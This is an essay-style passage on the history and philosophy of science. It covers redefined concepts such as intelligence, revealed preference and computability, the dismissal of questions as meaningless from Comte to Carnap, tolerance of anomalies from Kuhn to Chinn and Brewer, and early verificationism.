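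The old question of what intelligence is eventually came back. According to Taylor and Vickers, "intelligence" is now best described as an umbrella term that includes social and emotional awareness as well as IQ, and some researchers doubt that general intelligence exists in any significant sense.

### Preference

In everyday speech, a preference is a state of mind that helps explain a choice. Revealed-preference theory in economics instead takes choice as basic and treats preference as a formal representation of it, according to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*. Under this theory, a person who takes tea when coffee is available has revealed a preference for tea. The economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced the approach in 1938, was open about the change and said he wanted to free the theory of consumer behaviour from the concept of utility.

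The theory still rules out some patterns of choice. If someone takes tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea, no ranking of the three drinks can represent her choices. But "she took tea because she preferred it" no longer explains a single choice, since the preference is only a record of what she took.

The substitution happens when an economist uses preferences defined in this way to draw conclusions about what is good for people. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) made this a central complaint. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen objects that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to describe his choices, reflect his interests, represent his welfare and summarise his idea of what should be done. Suppose a man walks past the nearest bakery and pays more for the same bread at one that treats its workers better. His choice may well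 show what he thinks he should do, but it doesn't show that he is better off.

An economist can reply that the man must be better off, or he would not have gone. In *Rational Fools*, Sen calls this way of thinking "definitional egoism". It treats people as maximising their own utility whatever they do, so long as they are consistent. This is harmless as a description of the man's choices, but it is not evidence about his motives.

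### Computability

A more successful redefinition took place in logic. In the 1930s logicians needed an exact account of the functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules, with unlimited time and paper but no ingenuity. De Benedetto (2022), in *Frameworks, Models, and Case Studies*, treats the attempts to analyse this notion as explications.

One natural candidate for a definition of calculability was the class of primitive recursive functions, roughly those a computer program can calculate if the length of every loop is fixed before the loop starts. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that grows too fast to belong to this class, although anyone can work out its values by following a rule. Logicians could have declared that it was not really calculable, but they looked for a wider definition.

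In the 1930s, logicians proposed several formal definitions of a computable function. Alonzo Church used a notation for building functions out of other functions, Kurt Gödel used systems of equations, and Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. By 1937, Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that all three definitions cover exactly the same functions.

This agreement is impressive, because definitions with such different starting points could easily have disagreed. It doesn't prove that they captured the old notion, since they might all leave out the same thing. Church and Gödel had also discussed the problem with each other, although Turing worked separately. Gödel doubted Church's proposal until Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating changed his mind. The logician Emil Post complained in 1936 that calling the result a definition hid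 the fact that it was a discovery, which people needed to keep checking. They have kept checking it, and nobody has produced a generally accepted example of a function that a person could calculate by rule and a Turing machine could not.

### Questions an observer could ask

*Was the change announced?* Shannon, Boring and Samuelson all announced theirs, so asking this alone would have revealed very little. Because readers can drop an author's careful qualification, an observer should check later work that cites the definition, especially its conclusions, where "intelligence as the tests test it" is likely to become just "intelligence".

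*Has anyone named what the definition leaves out?* Shannon said that his left out meaning, and Boring said that his left out the special abilities. Strawson thought that an exact concept could shed light on an ordinary one only if somebody showed plainly how the two were connected and where they differed. Saying only that the definition is narrow is not enough, because readers who do not know what is missing cannot tell which conclusions are safe.

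One practical check is to write the old question in the field's current vocabulary and see whether it still sounds like a question. Someone who accepts Shannon's theory can still ask what a message means. Boring's definition, taken without the qualification, rules out asking whether the tests measure intelligence, because the answer is yes by definition. Noam Chomsky raised a related worry about behaviourism when he charged that B. F. Skinner's technical terms lost their meaning outside the laboratory.

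*Could any result count against the claim that the definition suits its target?* No result can refute the definition itself. Ackermann's function counted against one account of calculation. No performance by a slow and accurate worker could have counted against Boring's reply. Some readings of the reward hypothesis have the same weakness, because they make the hypothesis true of any behaviour.

The last question seems the most useful, because it can separate two uses of the same definition. A cycle of choices among tea, coffee and cocoa would count against revealed preference as an account of what people buy, but nothing the man at the bakery might do would count against the claim that he always does what is best for himself. An observer could have noticed this difference in 1938, almost forty years before Sen's essay.

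### When the new concept decides what people measure

These questions depend on contrary evidence reaching the observer, but a new concept also affects which evidence people collect. Dubova and Goldstone (2023), in *Carving joints into nature*, point out that psychologists have hoped for more than forty years that brain imaging would improve their classification of mental processes, yet the traditional division into perception, attention, memory and so on has hardly changed. They think it more likely that the categories shaped the evidence later researchers used to judge them, though the early psychologists may have got it right.

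They describe several ways this could happen. Researchers seldom look for differences among things they have put in the same category. They measure a category's defining features more accurately than other features, and they design experiments and report results in terms of existing categories. The classification can also change the things classified. If schools give harder work to children with high test scores, those children will probably learn more, and the scores will look like better predictors than they otherwise would have.

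Dubova and Goldstone present these as candidate mechanisms, and some philosophers doubt that concepts influence perception as strongly as the argument suggests. But a redefined target carries the risk whether or not concepts influence perception. For example, a test maker who keeps only new questions whose results agree with existing tests will throw out any that slow, careful people answer unusually well. The results of the remaining questions will agree with one another, which will look like evidence for the definition.

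An observer can also ask whether anyone still keeps records that do not depend on the new concept. Boring knew the tests missed something important about surgeons because the army had other ways of identifying good ones. If the army had chosen its surgeons by test score, the low scorers would never have operated, and nobody would have found out that they could be good surgeons.

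## Dismissing questions as meaningless

When a field redefines its target, an old question can disappear without anyone noticing. Dismissing a question is easier to notice, because somebody has to say that it does not deserve an answer. But people say this for quite different reasons, and readers can't tell which from words like "idle" and "futile".

### Four verdicts

A person who dismisses a question may mean that

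- it has no meaning, like asking what lies north of the North Pole;
- nobody can ever answer it, like asking how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died;
- nobody can answer it yet, like asking in 1600 how far away the stars are; or
- it is not worth answering, like asking how many blades of grass grow in a particular park.

Inquiry closes for good only when people decide that a question has no meaning or can never be answered. Someone who thinks it can't be answered yet has a reason to build better instruments, and someone who thinks it isn't worth answering can change their mind if an answer becomes easier to get or more useful. The judgment that a question isn't worth answering can still last for decades if people who work on the question have trouble finding jobs.

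The claim that a question is meaningless is harder to refute than the prediction that it will never be answered. One new method can refute the prediction, but someone who thinks the question is meaningless can say that any proposed answer is an answer to some other question.

### Comte and the chemistry of the stars

At the start of the second volume of his *Cours de philosophie positive* (1835), the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that sight is the only sense that reaches the stars, so we cannot answer any question about them that does not come down to visual observation. Astronomers could learn the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of heavenly bodies, but never their chemical composition. Comte considered questions about composition unanswerable rather than meaningless, and he understood what it would mean for a star to contain iron.

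In the same lecture, Comte said he expected somebody to measure the distance to a star before long. Nobody had yet done so, and Friedrich Bessel published such a distance in 1838. But Comte thought that we could never know the universe as a whole, and that it had no real importance for us except to our curiosity.

*Auguste Comte's Blunder* (Hearnshaw, 2010) traces how astronomers proved Comte wrong about the chemistry of stars. In 1814 and 1823 Joseph Fraunhofer studied the dark lines that appear when a prism or grating spreads out the light of the Sun and a few bright stars. He found that Sirius and Betelgeuse have different spectra. Other researchers then examined the light of sparks and flames in the laboratory, where each element gives off its own set of bright lines. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff concluded that the Sun contains sodium, because certain dark lines in sunlight match sodium's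 bright lines. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of some 50 stars. They reported nine elements in Aldebaran but apparently misidentified four of them.

Comte's premise was right, since these astronomers still relied on light from the stars. But he wrongly assumed that he knew everything light could reveal. He wrote that measuring angles and elapsed time was the only means astronomers had.

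Comte also told his readers to suspend judgement whenever they could not see clearly whether a question could be answered, and complained that people seldom did so. He should have suspended judgement about the chemistry of the stars. In 1835 nobody knew that Fraunhofer's lines had anything to do with chemistry, but the lines differed between stars and nobody could explain why. Comte had evidently not read about them.

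Comte would have been right for a long time if he had said "not yet." Astronomers needed about another century to measure how much of each element a star contains, because they first needed atomic theory and an account of how spectral lines form. In 1925 Cecilia Payne estimated the relative amounts of 18 elements and correctly found that hydrogen and helium predominate, though she doubted the result. Hearnshaw attributes the delay to missing physics, and Comte's verdict doesn't seem to have held anyone back.

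### Hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only probabilities. A physicist who sends a particle through a magnet may be able to calculate only that it has an even chance of turning up or down. Physicists had already explained the statistical behaviour of gases by the motions of individual molecules, so it was natural to ask whether quantum probabilities also depend on further facts that the theory leaves out. They call these supposed facts hidden variables.

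For decades, many physicists set aside the question of whether hidden variables underlie quantum mechanics. Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, cites Wolfgang Pauli and Werner Heisenberg among those who thought the possibility had little interest, which amounts to judging the question not worth answering. In a passage that Information Philosopher's *EPR Experiments* reproduces, Bell describes the orthodox view as holding that it is "futile to try to see behind the observed phenomena", which could mean either that the question can never be answered or that it is not worth answering.

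Other physicists thought the question was already answered, because in 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann had published an apparent proof that hidden variables were impossible. Believing that a question is already answered stops work on it as effectively as the four verdicts do.

In quantum mechanics, the average of the sum of two quantities over many particles equals the sum of their averages. Von Neumann's proof assumes that the same holds for each hidden state. In suitable units, measuring a particle's spin along either of two perpendicular axes gives +1 or −1. Physicists can also measure the sum of these two quantities in a third experiment, with the magnet turned to another angle, and this gives +√2 or −√2. A hidden state fixes every result exactly, so its averages are simply the results, and two numbers that are each +1 or −1 cannot add up to +√2 or −√2. Von Neumann concluded that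 there are no hidden states.

Bell replied that the three results come from three different experiments, which nobody can perform on the particle at once. The results the particle would give in each need not add up. Only the averages over many hidden states must add up, and Bell wrote down a simple model in which they do. David Bohm had already constructed a more serious hidden-variable theory in 1952, which should have made people suspicious of the proof.

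Oddly, though, Bohm's theory allowed the setting of one instrument to affect a distant particle instantly. Bell (1964), in *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox*, proved that any hidden-variable theory that matches quantum mechanics exactly must allow something similar. He considered two particles that form together and fly apart. Quantum mechanics predicts that measuring both along the same direction always gives opposite results. Suppose that neither measurement can affect the other, an assumption called locality. Then each particle must already have a definite result for every direction, because an experimenter can predict that result with certainty by measuring its partner.

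A simplified version of the rest of the proof needs only three directions: a and c, which are at right angles, and b, which is halfway between them. If a particle's preset results for a and c differ, its preset result for b must differ from one of them. So the probability that the results for a and c differ is at most the sum of the probabilities for a and b and for b and c. Experimenters can check this by measuring one particle along one direction and its partner along another. Since partners have opposite preset results, the two measurements match exactly when a single particle's preset results for those directions differ. Quantum mechanics predicts that they match with probability (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the directions. This is about 14.6 per cent at 45 degrees and 50 per cent at 90 degrees. With local hidden variables, the probability at 90 degrees could be at most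 twice that at 45 degrees, or about 29 per cent.

Bell's paper drew little attention at first. It collected fewer than a dozen citations in its first six years, according to the American Physical Society's *John Stewart Bell Quietly Rings in New Era of Quantum Theory*. Experimenters began to test Bell's theorem in the 1970s, and their results agreed with quantum mechanics. The science journalist Garisto cites the historian David Kaiser's view that philosophically inclined physicists now have a place in the field, which they did not have in Bohm's day or Bell's.

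The physicists who dismissed hidden variables were right to doubt local ones but wrong to think there was nothing to find out. Non-local theories such as Bohm's remain possible, so Bell made only part of the question of whether hidden variables exist testable.

### Einstein and absolute simultaneity

Before 1905, nearly everyone assumed that whether two distant events happened at the same time had one answer for all observers. In his popular account, *Relativity*, Einstein (1920) imagines lightning striking a railway line at two distant places. He asks whether it makes sense to say that the two flashes were simultaneous, expects the reader to answer with a decided "Yes", and then asks what the statement means. Henri Poincaré had made a similar point in 1898. Poincaré's remark that we have no direct intuition of whether events in different places are simultaneous is quoted in an editors' note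 to *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* in Einstein's collected papers.

Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, starts with the undisputed point that saying a train arrives at seven o'clock means that its arrival and the hand of a watch reaching seven are simultaneous. This works for events next to the watch. But a clock at A and another at B give only an "A time" and a "B time", and people need a rule before they can compare the two.

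Einstein's rule uses light. Somebody sends a flash from A at time t_A, a mirror at B reflects it at time t_B on B's clock, and it returns to A at time t′_A. The clocks agree if

t_B − t_A = t′_A − t_B

so that light takes as long to go as to return. If the flash leaves A at noon and returns two seconds later, B's clock should have read one second past noon when the light arrived.

He then applies the rule to a moving rod. He assumes that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in uniform motion and that the speed of light, c, does not depend on the motion of its source. People standing still measure the rod's length as r and its speed as v, and the clocks at its ends agree with theirs. A flash from the back of the rod takes r/(c − v) to reach the front, because the front is moving away from it, and only r/(c + v) to return, because the back is moving toward it. People riding on the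 rod see that their clocks recorded different times for the two trips, so by the same rule they conclude that the clocks disagree. Two events can therefore be simultaneous for the people standing still but not for those on the rod.

The question "Were the flashes simultaneous?" thus becomes "Were they simultaneous according to clocks at rest in this system?", which people can answer by reading the clocks. When Einstein said the old question had "no meaning", he was rejecting only the idea that simultaneity is absolute.

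The same formulas explain why the old question seemed sensible. The two groups disagree about the clocks by roughly rv/c². For a train 300 metres long moving at 50 metres per second, that is less than a trillionth of a second, which nobody could have noticed in ordinary life.

A defender of absolute simultaneity could say that it exists but that nobody can detect it. Einstein did not refute this, but he showed that physics could do without both absolute simultaneity and the "ether", the medium that was supposed to carry light. According to a note in Physics LibreTexts' *Appendix A (Part 1)*, which reprints Einstein's paper, earlier physicists had reconciled the ether with awkward experimental results by devising models in which solid bodies dragged it along. Einstein's theory made these patches unnecessary.

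Even so, his dismissal of absolute simultaneity need not be permanent. Bell noted that a hidden-variable theory that matches quantum mechanics would need an instantaneous influence, so it could not treat all uniformly moving observers equally, as relativity does. A physicist who takes such a theory seriously has a reason to ask about absolute simultaneity again.

### Testing the difference

Einstein's example suggests that a sound dismissal gives a reason the person asking could accept and explains why the question seemed sensible, while an unsound one rests only on the criterion in dispute. Einstein's opponents already used clocks and light signals, and they knew that experiments had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether. By contrast, when the logical positivists dismissed metaphysics and ethics, and when John Watson excluded consciousness from psychology, they seem to have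 relied on criteria that the people asking did not share.

Comte is a problem for this test because he appears to pass it. An astronomer in 1835 could easily have agreed that nobody can touch or taste a star. It was also obvious why the question of what stars are made of seemed sensible, since chemists answer it every day about things they can put in a flask. Yet Comte was wrong to say that nobody could ever answer it. A reason for saying "never" has to cover methods that nobody has thought of, which a list of current methods cannot do, and nothing fixed what astronomers could do with light. Mathematicians can sometimes rule out every method. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, and his proof covers every possible construction because the rules fix exactly what the tools can do.

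Von Neumann's proof is harder to judge. It rested on an assumption about averages that a believer in hidden variables had no reason to accept, so in principle anyone could have caught the mistake in 1932. But Bell admits that the assumption looks very reasonable at first sight. Physicists who applied the test carefully at the time might still have accepted the proof, because the test depends on how well people understand the reason they are testing.

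Anyone who dismisses a question as meaningless should explain why it seemed sensible, but it is easy to give a bad explanation. Anyone can say that their opponents are misled by habit or bad grammar. Einstein's explanation was much better because the theory that replaced the old question also predicted how small the disagreement between observers about which events are simultaneous would be.

### Questions inside and outside a framework

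The strongest defence of dismissal came from Carnap, a former member of the Vienna group. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), he calls a system of rules for talking about some kind of thing a "linguistic framework". The framework of numbers includes words like "five" and "prime" and the rules for using them. Someone who has adopted it can ask whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred, and work out that 101 is one. Carnap calls this an internal question. Whether King Arthur really lived is also an internal question, but it belongs to the framework of physical things, where people must settle questions with evidence.

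Philosophers also ask whether there really are numbers. As an internal question this is trivial, since five is a number. Philosophers usually reply that they mean a question that comes before adopting the framework, which Carnap calls an external question. He thinks the only clear way to understand it is as a practical choice about whether to adopt the framework, which people should base on how efficient, fruitful and simple it is.

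Carnap imagines one philosopher who believes that numbers are real and another who denies it. He cannot think of any evidence that both would accept as relevant, so he calls their question a pseudo-question "until both parties to the controversy offer a common interpretation" of it, which would include saying what could count as evidence.

Carnap's argument is much better than a bare appeal to the verification criterion. He asks the disputants only for evidence they would accept, and he attributes their confusion to a practical question being put in the form of a factual one. He recasts traditional debates more than he dissolves them, as SIUE's lecture notes *Carnap, "Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology"* point out. He ends by warning that dogmatic prohibitions on forms of language have held back science in the past.

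Quine (1951), in *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, objected that the distinction depends partly on notation. Logicians sometimes reserve certain letters, such as n, for numbers. "Are there numbers?" is then about whether those letters stand for anything, which looks like a question about the whole framework. But if the same letters can also stand for other things, numbers are just one group among many, and the question is of the same kind as "Are there primes above a hundred?" Quine thought nothing important could depend on this choice of letters.

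Quine also had a deeper objection. Carnap could give up the point about notation if he could still distinguish analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, from synthetic truths, which depend on facts. Quine had just attacked that distinction in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). In his view, experience tests science as a whole rather than one statement at a time. A physicist who adopts relativity is also choosing a convenient framework, and the decision to talk about numbers differs from this only in degree. Questions about what exists are then "on a par with questions of natural science".

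Philosophers still disagree about whether Quine refuted Carnap's distinction between internal and external questions. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, reports that most regard the distinction as long since refuted, largely because of Quine, but argues that the criticisms miss its central points. If Quine was right, nobody can dismiss a question merely by showing that it concerns the choice of a framework. But the practical difference may be small, since Quine's own advice on choosing a framework was "tolerance and an experimental spirit", which Carnap noted with approval.

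The history of hidden variables points to a different weakness in Carnap's approach. In 1960, a physicist following his advice could reasonably have called the dispute over them a pseudo-question, since nobody had described an experiment that would move both sides. Because of the word "until", the physicist could have changed this verdict in 1964, when Bell described one. But Bell found it because he had taken the question seriously before anyone knew how to test it, and he might not have done so if he had accepted the verdict.

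## Declining tolerance of anomalies

Comte might have been less sure of his verdict on the stars if he had known about the unexplained dark lines in their light. Anomalies, results that the accepted view cannot explain, often keep a question open in this way, but only if people record them and admit that they have no explanation. Anomaly tolerance is the willingness to do both, and the warning sign is its decline over time.

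Tolerance of anomalies is different from the number of anomalies, which can fall because researchers have resolved them. An overfitted theory shows no anomalies at all. A single hostile reception also doesn't establish that tolerance has declined. For example, psychologists resisted John Garcia's experiments on learning in rats, but to treat this as evidence of a decline, we would need to know how psychologists had treated equally awkward results a generation earlier.

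### Why most anomalies can wait

Kuhn's *Structure of Scientific Revolutions* discusses an anomaly in the motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. This point moves slowly around the earth, but calculations from Newton's theory of gravity gave only half the observed speed. Mathematicians failed to explain the difference for sixty years. A few, including Alexis Clairaut, suggested changing the inverse-square law, by which the pull of gravity falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics and that the law did not need changing.

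Kuhn thinks this patience is normal and usually right. Every theory has discrepancies, and most are eventually explained, often by work that nobody expected to be relevant. Newton's theory also gave the wrong speed for sound, until experiments on heat done for another purpose explained the difference. A scientist who stopped to examine every anomaly would seldom get anything important done.

In *Normal Science*, Schindler argues that Kuhn's scientists are pragmatic about anomalies, and that nothing in Kuhn's text supports the common reading that they are dogmatic in ordinary times. An observer could tell the two attitudes apart by how scientists respond to an anomaly. Pragmatic astronomers in 1740 would readily have said that the moon's perigee was a problem they had not solved, while dogmatic ones would have denied the measurements or changed the subject.

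Patience also helps guard against rejecting a true theory because of a single mistake, which Williamson says can happen when a field drops a theory at the first counterexample. He calls such a method "error-fragile", a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg.

Suppose researchers test a true theory 100 times, and each test has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly contradicting it. The chance that the theory passes every test is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the researchers drop the theory only when a second, independent test confirms the bad result, the chance of a false refutation falls to 1 in 10,000 each time, and the chance that they keep the theory rises to about 99 per cent.

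This protection depends on the laboratories' tests being independent, but Williamson points out that every laboratory may use the same faulty design or overlook the same source of interference. As Pierre Duhem noted, a prediction also rests on assumptions about the apparatus, so it may fail because an assumption is wrong even though the theory is right. A field therefore needs to be able to keep a theory even when a contrary result is repeatable and nobody can find the error.

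Scientists can also lose patience with an anomaly for a good reason. In what Kuhn calls a crisis, they come to see it as more than another puzzle, and the most eminent people in the field turn to it. This may happen because the anomaly threatens a basic principle, has practical consequences, as errors in astronomy had for the calendar in Copernicus's time, or has simply lasted so long. Researchers in a crisis are no longer content to leave the anomaly unexplained, but they write about it more than ever. Declining tolerance is more worrying when researchers stop recording the anomaly.

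### Polanyi and the theory nobody wanted

The chemist Michael Polanyi defended this sort of resistance, although he had personal reasons to resent it. Around 1914 he began to publish a theory of adsorption, in which gas molecules collect on the surface of a solid. He proposed that the solid attracts molecules some distance away, so the gas can build up a dense film many molecules thick. Most chemists came to prefer Irving Langmuir's theory, in which the molecules stick to the surface in a single layer. They thought that the forces between atoms were electrical and could not act over the distances Polanyi's theory required. When he presented his evidence in Berlin, Fritz Haber and Albert Einstein told him that he had ignored what physicists knew about the structure of matter.

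Quantum mechanics later removed this objection. Fritz London, one of the young theorists on Polanyi's team (Bunsenmagazin, 2016), worked out a force between neutral molecules that the layers in between do not block. He and Polanyi applied it to adsorption in 1930, but most chemists kept ignoring the theory for years.

Polanyi told this story in the journal *Science* in 1963 and said he thought his colleagues could not have avoided the mistake. He argued that scientists need a shared view of nature to work together, and that they have to presume evidence against it is wrong even when they cannot say why. Otherwise their journals would fill up with nonsense. He admitted that this policy was dangerous and that dissenters took serious risks, and he wanted scientists to be honest about both.

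This is a good defence of what happened before 1930, but a weaker one of what happened afterwards, because the main reason for rejecting the theory had gone by then. Chemists had some excuse, since Langmuir's theory worked well for many surfaces and they had little need of another. Still, people can notice at the time when a rejection outlasts its stated reason, as a chemist in 1935 could have done here.

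Kuhn and Polanyi agree closely about the value of resistance, but they may not have reached their views independently. According to a biographical article in HYLE, a journal on the philosophy of chemistry, when Kuhn presented a paper on the subject, Polanyi commented that he had been trying to draw attention to the same view. Jacobs (2006), in *Michael Polanyi and Thomas Kuhn*, argues that Polanyi probably influenced Kuhn's book. Williamson's argument is more useful support because it follows from the chance of error and doesn't depend on either man's reading of history.

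### What people do with a result that does not fit

*The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) provides a way to classify resistance to anomalies, which neither Kuhn nor Polanyi does. Chinn and Brewer were studying how to teach science to students who already hold mistaken theories, and they gathered cases from classrooms, psychology experiments and the history of science. They found the same seven responses in scientists and schoolchildren. The responses differ in whether people accept the anomalous result, whether they explain it (or explain it away), and whether they change their theory.

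| Response | Accept the result? | Explain it? | Change the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring it | No | No | No |
| Rejecting it | No | Yes, as an error or a fraud | No |
| Excluding it as outside the theory's subject | Yes, or undecided | No | No |
| Holding it in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No |
| Reinterpreting it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Making a peripheral change | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Changing theories | Yes | Yes | Yes |

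Holding a result in abeyance means accepting it and expecting to explain it later, which is almost exactly what anomaly tolerance requires. When a theory's supporters ignore, reject or exclude a result, they no longer feel they have to explain it. People who respond in one of the remaining three ways believe they have explained the result, so they no longer see it as an anomaly.

Scientists showed two of these responses to evidence of a meteor impact. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues reported that a layer of Italian rock from the time the dinosaurs died out contained far more iridium than expected, and argued that a meteor or comet had brought it. Palaeontologists later held a conference on mass extinctions where nobody mentioned iridium, although Alvarez was there. Other scientists accepted the measurement but suggested that the iridium had seeped down from the limestone above. This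 explanation was much more useful than silence because geologists could check it.

Excluding an anomaly from one field does less damage when another field takes it up. From 1828 onwards, scientists treated Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, at various times as a problem for biology, chemistry, the study of electrical conductivity and the theory of heat. While it remained unsolved, theorists in each field could say that it belonged to another. The observations stayed in print, however, and in 1905 Einstein explained the motion as the result of molecules hitting the particles.

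Rejecting an anomalous result can be healthy. When the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, one critic said that Weber could have got his signal from pure noise. Other groups failed to repeat his result, and the waves that physicists detected in 2015 were far too weak for his instruments to pick up. Chinn and Brewer quote another physicist, Richard Muller, who says that anyone who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery out of hand will be right 95 per cent of the time. That is a good record for an individual, but a field in which everyone followed the rule would miss the other 5 per cent, which presumably includes most of what its members would later want to know.

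*An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) later tested their list and generally confirmed it, but added an eighth response, in which people say they are unsure whether the data are valid. This response also keeps a result available rather than rejecting it, and it may be the most sensible response to a surprising report that no one has yet repeated.

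The list describes individuals, and within a field some people may ignore a result while others work on it. A decline in the field's tolerance would therefore mean that a smaller share of its members hold results in abeyance and a larger share ignore, reject or exclude them.

### Uranus and Mercury

In 1821, Alexis Bouvard published tables of the motion of Uranus. He could not find an orbit that fitted both the recent observations and some older ones, made by astronomers who had mistaken the planet for a star, so he based his tables on the recent ones. But he told his readers about the conflict and left it to later astronomers to find out whether the old observations were bad or some unknown body was disturbing the planet.

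Uranus soon began to depart from the new tables as well. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England separately calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause these departures. In September 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, gradually moves around the sun, mainly because the other planets pull on Mercury. But it moves slightly faster than their pull can explain. Later measurements put the excess at about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) a century.

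Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault said he had watched a small dark disc cross the sun. Le Verrier questioned him and believed him, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for about fifty years, especially during eclipses, but never confirmed that it existed.

Asaph Hall tried a different approach in 1894. He suggested that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This would produce the right excess for Mercury, but only because Hall had chosen the number to do so, and it later proved inconsistent with the motion of the moon. In 1915 Einstein obtained the excess from general relativity, in which the perihelion advances on each orbit by an angle of

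6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

Here G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the mass of the sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. Astronomers already knew all of these values, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. For Mercury the formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds per century.

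Looking for another planet was reasonable in 1860, since that method had found Neptune and nobody could have known it would fail for Mercury. Most astronomers certainly kept Newton's law, but Hall did propose changing it, so Kuhn slightly overstates the case when he says that no one seriously questioned the theory because of Mercury. He also says that Mercury played no part in the crisis that led to relativity. Chinn and Brewer give Mercury as their example of abeyance. Although Vulcan and Hall's exponent were attempts at a peripheral change, neither won general acceptance, so the field as a whole left the matter open.

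The astronomers' tolerance was valuable even though they were looking for the wrong thing. They kept a figure for the excess in print for more than half a century, so Einstein could test his theory against it immediately. The warning sign was absent in both cases, although Newton's theory proved exact enough for only one of them. Tolerance of anomalies therefore shows that a field's members are in a position to discover a mistake, but not whether they have made one.

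### What people could have measured at the time

Willingness to consider anomalies cannot be observed directly, but one visible effect is the quality of the reasons people give for rejecting results. In a 1982 study that Chinn and Brewer describe, chemistry undergraduates obtained correct laboratory data that contradicted their beliefs, and 45 per cent of them declared the data wrong. Of these students, 53 per cent named a particular fault in the method, while 47 per cent gave a vague explanation or just asserted that there must have been a fault. Researchers could sort a field's published criticisms of anomalous results in the same way, decade by decade. A growing share of vague criticisms would suggest declining tolerance, because other researchers can check a claim only if it names a specific fault.

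Editors have better evidence than readers of why papers are rejected, because referees' reports are normally confidential when written. The Royal Society has reports on papers submitted to it since 1831, which could show historians why referees turned papers away. One of them, *Referee's report by Michael Polanyi on two papers* (1946), concerns work by Charles Kemball and Eric Rideal on the adsorption of vapours on liquid mercury. An outsider in 1946 would have had to rely on published replies and reviews, which leave out most of the papers that were never published.

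Lists of known exceptions are easier to find. In 1895 Simon Newcomb published a study of the inner planets that listed several discrepancies between theory and observation, including one in Mercury's orbit and one in Venus's. Relativity explained the discrepancy for Mercury, while the one for Venus turned out to need no new physics. Newcomb could not have known this, so he had good reason to list both.

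Specialist surveys are a better place to look for lists of unexplained anomalies than textbooks, which seldom have them. Kuhn remarks that textbooks do not discuss the problems scientists have failed to solve, and he doesn't consider this a bias, since their purpose is to train students in methods that work. Comparing successive surveys to see what became of each anomaly is more informative than counting anomalies, because the count also rises when better instruments turn up new discrepancies. The field has made progress if an anomaly disappears and somebody has published an explanation. But if several disappear and nobody has said why, people have probably become less willing to mention them.

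The treatment of people who report anomalies is the hardest of these signs to interpret. Polanyi's career survived, but he also did important work on crystals, cellulose and the rates of chemical reactions. A chemist who had only the theory of adsorption might have had to leave the profession, and we would probably not have heard of him. Careers also end for many other reasons, so one or two cases prove very little.

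A fairer comparison is between how a field treats people who bring weak evidence against the accepted view and how it treats people who bring equally weak evidence for it. Lescarbault, an amateur with home-made equipment, received the Legion of Honour in 1860 for reporting a planet that does not exist. His report would have saved Newton's theory. This one case doesn't show whether astronomers would have been as generous to an amateur whose observation counted against Newton. With enough cases on both sides, an observer could tell whether a field had become stricter about all evidence, which is often an improvement, or only about evidence against the accepted view.

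## Verificationism: which signs were visible, and when

The logical positivists published most versions of their criterion of meaning, and many of the objections to it, so an observer could have followed the argument year by year. They wanted a test that would exclude metaphysics but admit everything scientists say, including claims about things nobody can see, such as electrons, but each version excluded or admitted too much.

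### From conclusive verification to confirmation

In 1928 Carnap counted a statement as factual if people could at least conceive of an experience that would support it or its negation, even if the support fell short of proof. Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, traces a stricter version to Ludwig Wittgenstein. In December 1929 Wittgenstein told Moritz Schlick, the professor around whom the Vienna group had formed, and the philosopher Friedrich Waismann that if he could never verify a proposition completely, he could not have meant anything by it. Schlick and Waismann both endorsed the view in print in 1930. Waismann wrote that a statement that "cannot be verified conclusively is not verifiable at all" and has no meaning (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle*).

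Carnap and Wittgenstein also differed in that Carnap wanted to know which sentences have a meaning, while Wittgenstein wanted to know what their meaning consists in. A philosopher can answer the first question without answering the second, but for a few years the Vienna group tended to treat them as one question.

If a sentence must be conclusively verifiable to be meaningful, scientific laws are ruled out. "Arsenic is poisonous" covers an unlimited number of cases, and nobody can check them all. The requirement would also make some sentences meaningful but their denials meaningless. One red-legged stork verifies "At least one stork is red-legged", but no number of storks can verify "No stork is red-legged". If the test is conclusive falsification instead, the denial passes and the original fails. Even a test that accepts either kind of proof excludes "Every liquid has a boiling point", because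 there are always more liquids to try, and refuting it would require showing that some liquid doesn't boil at any temperature.

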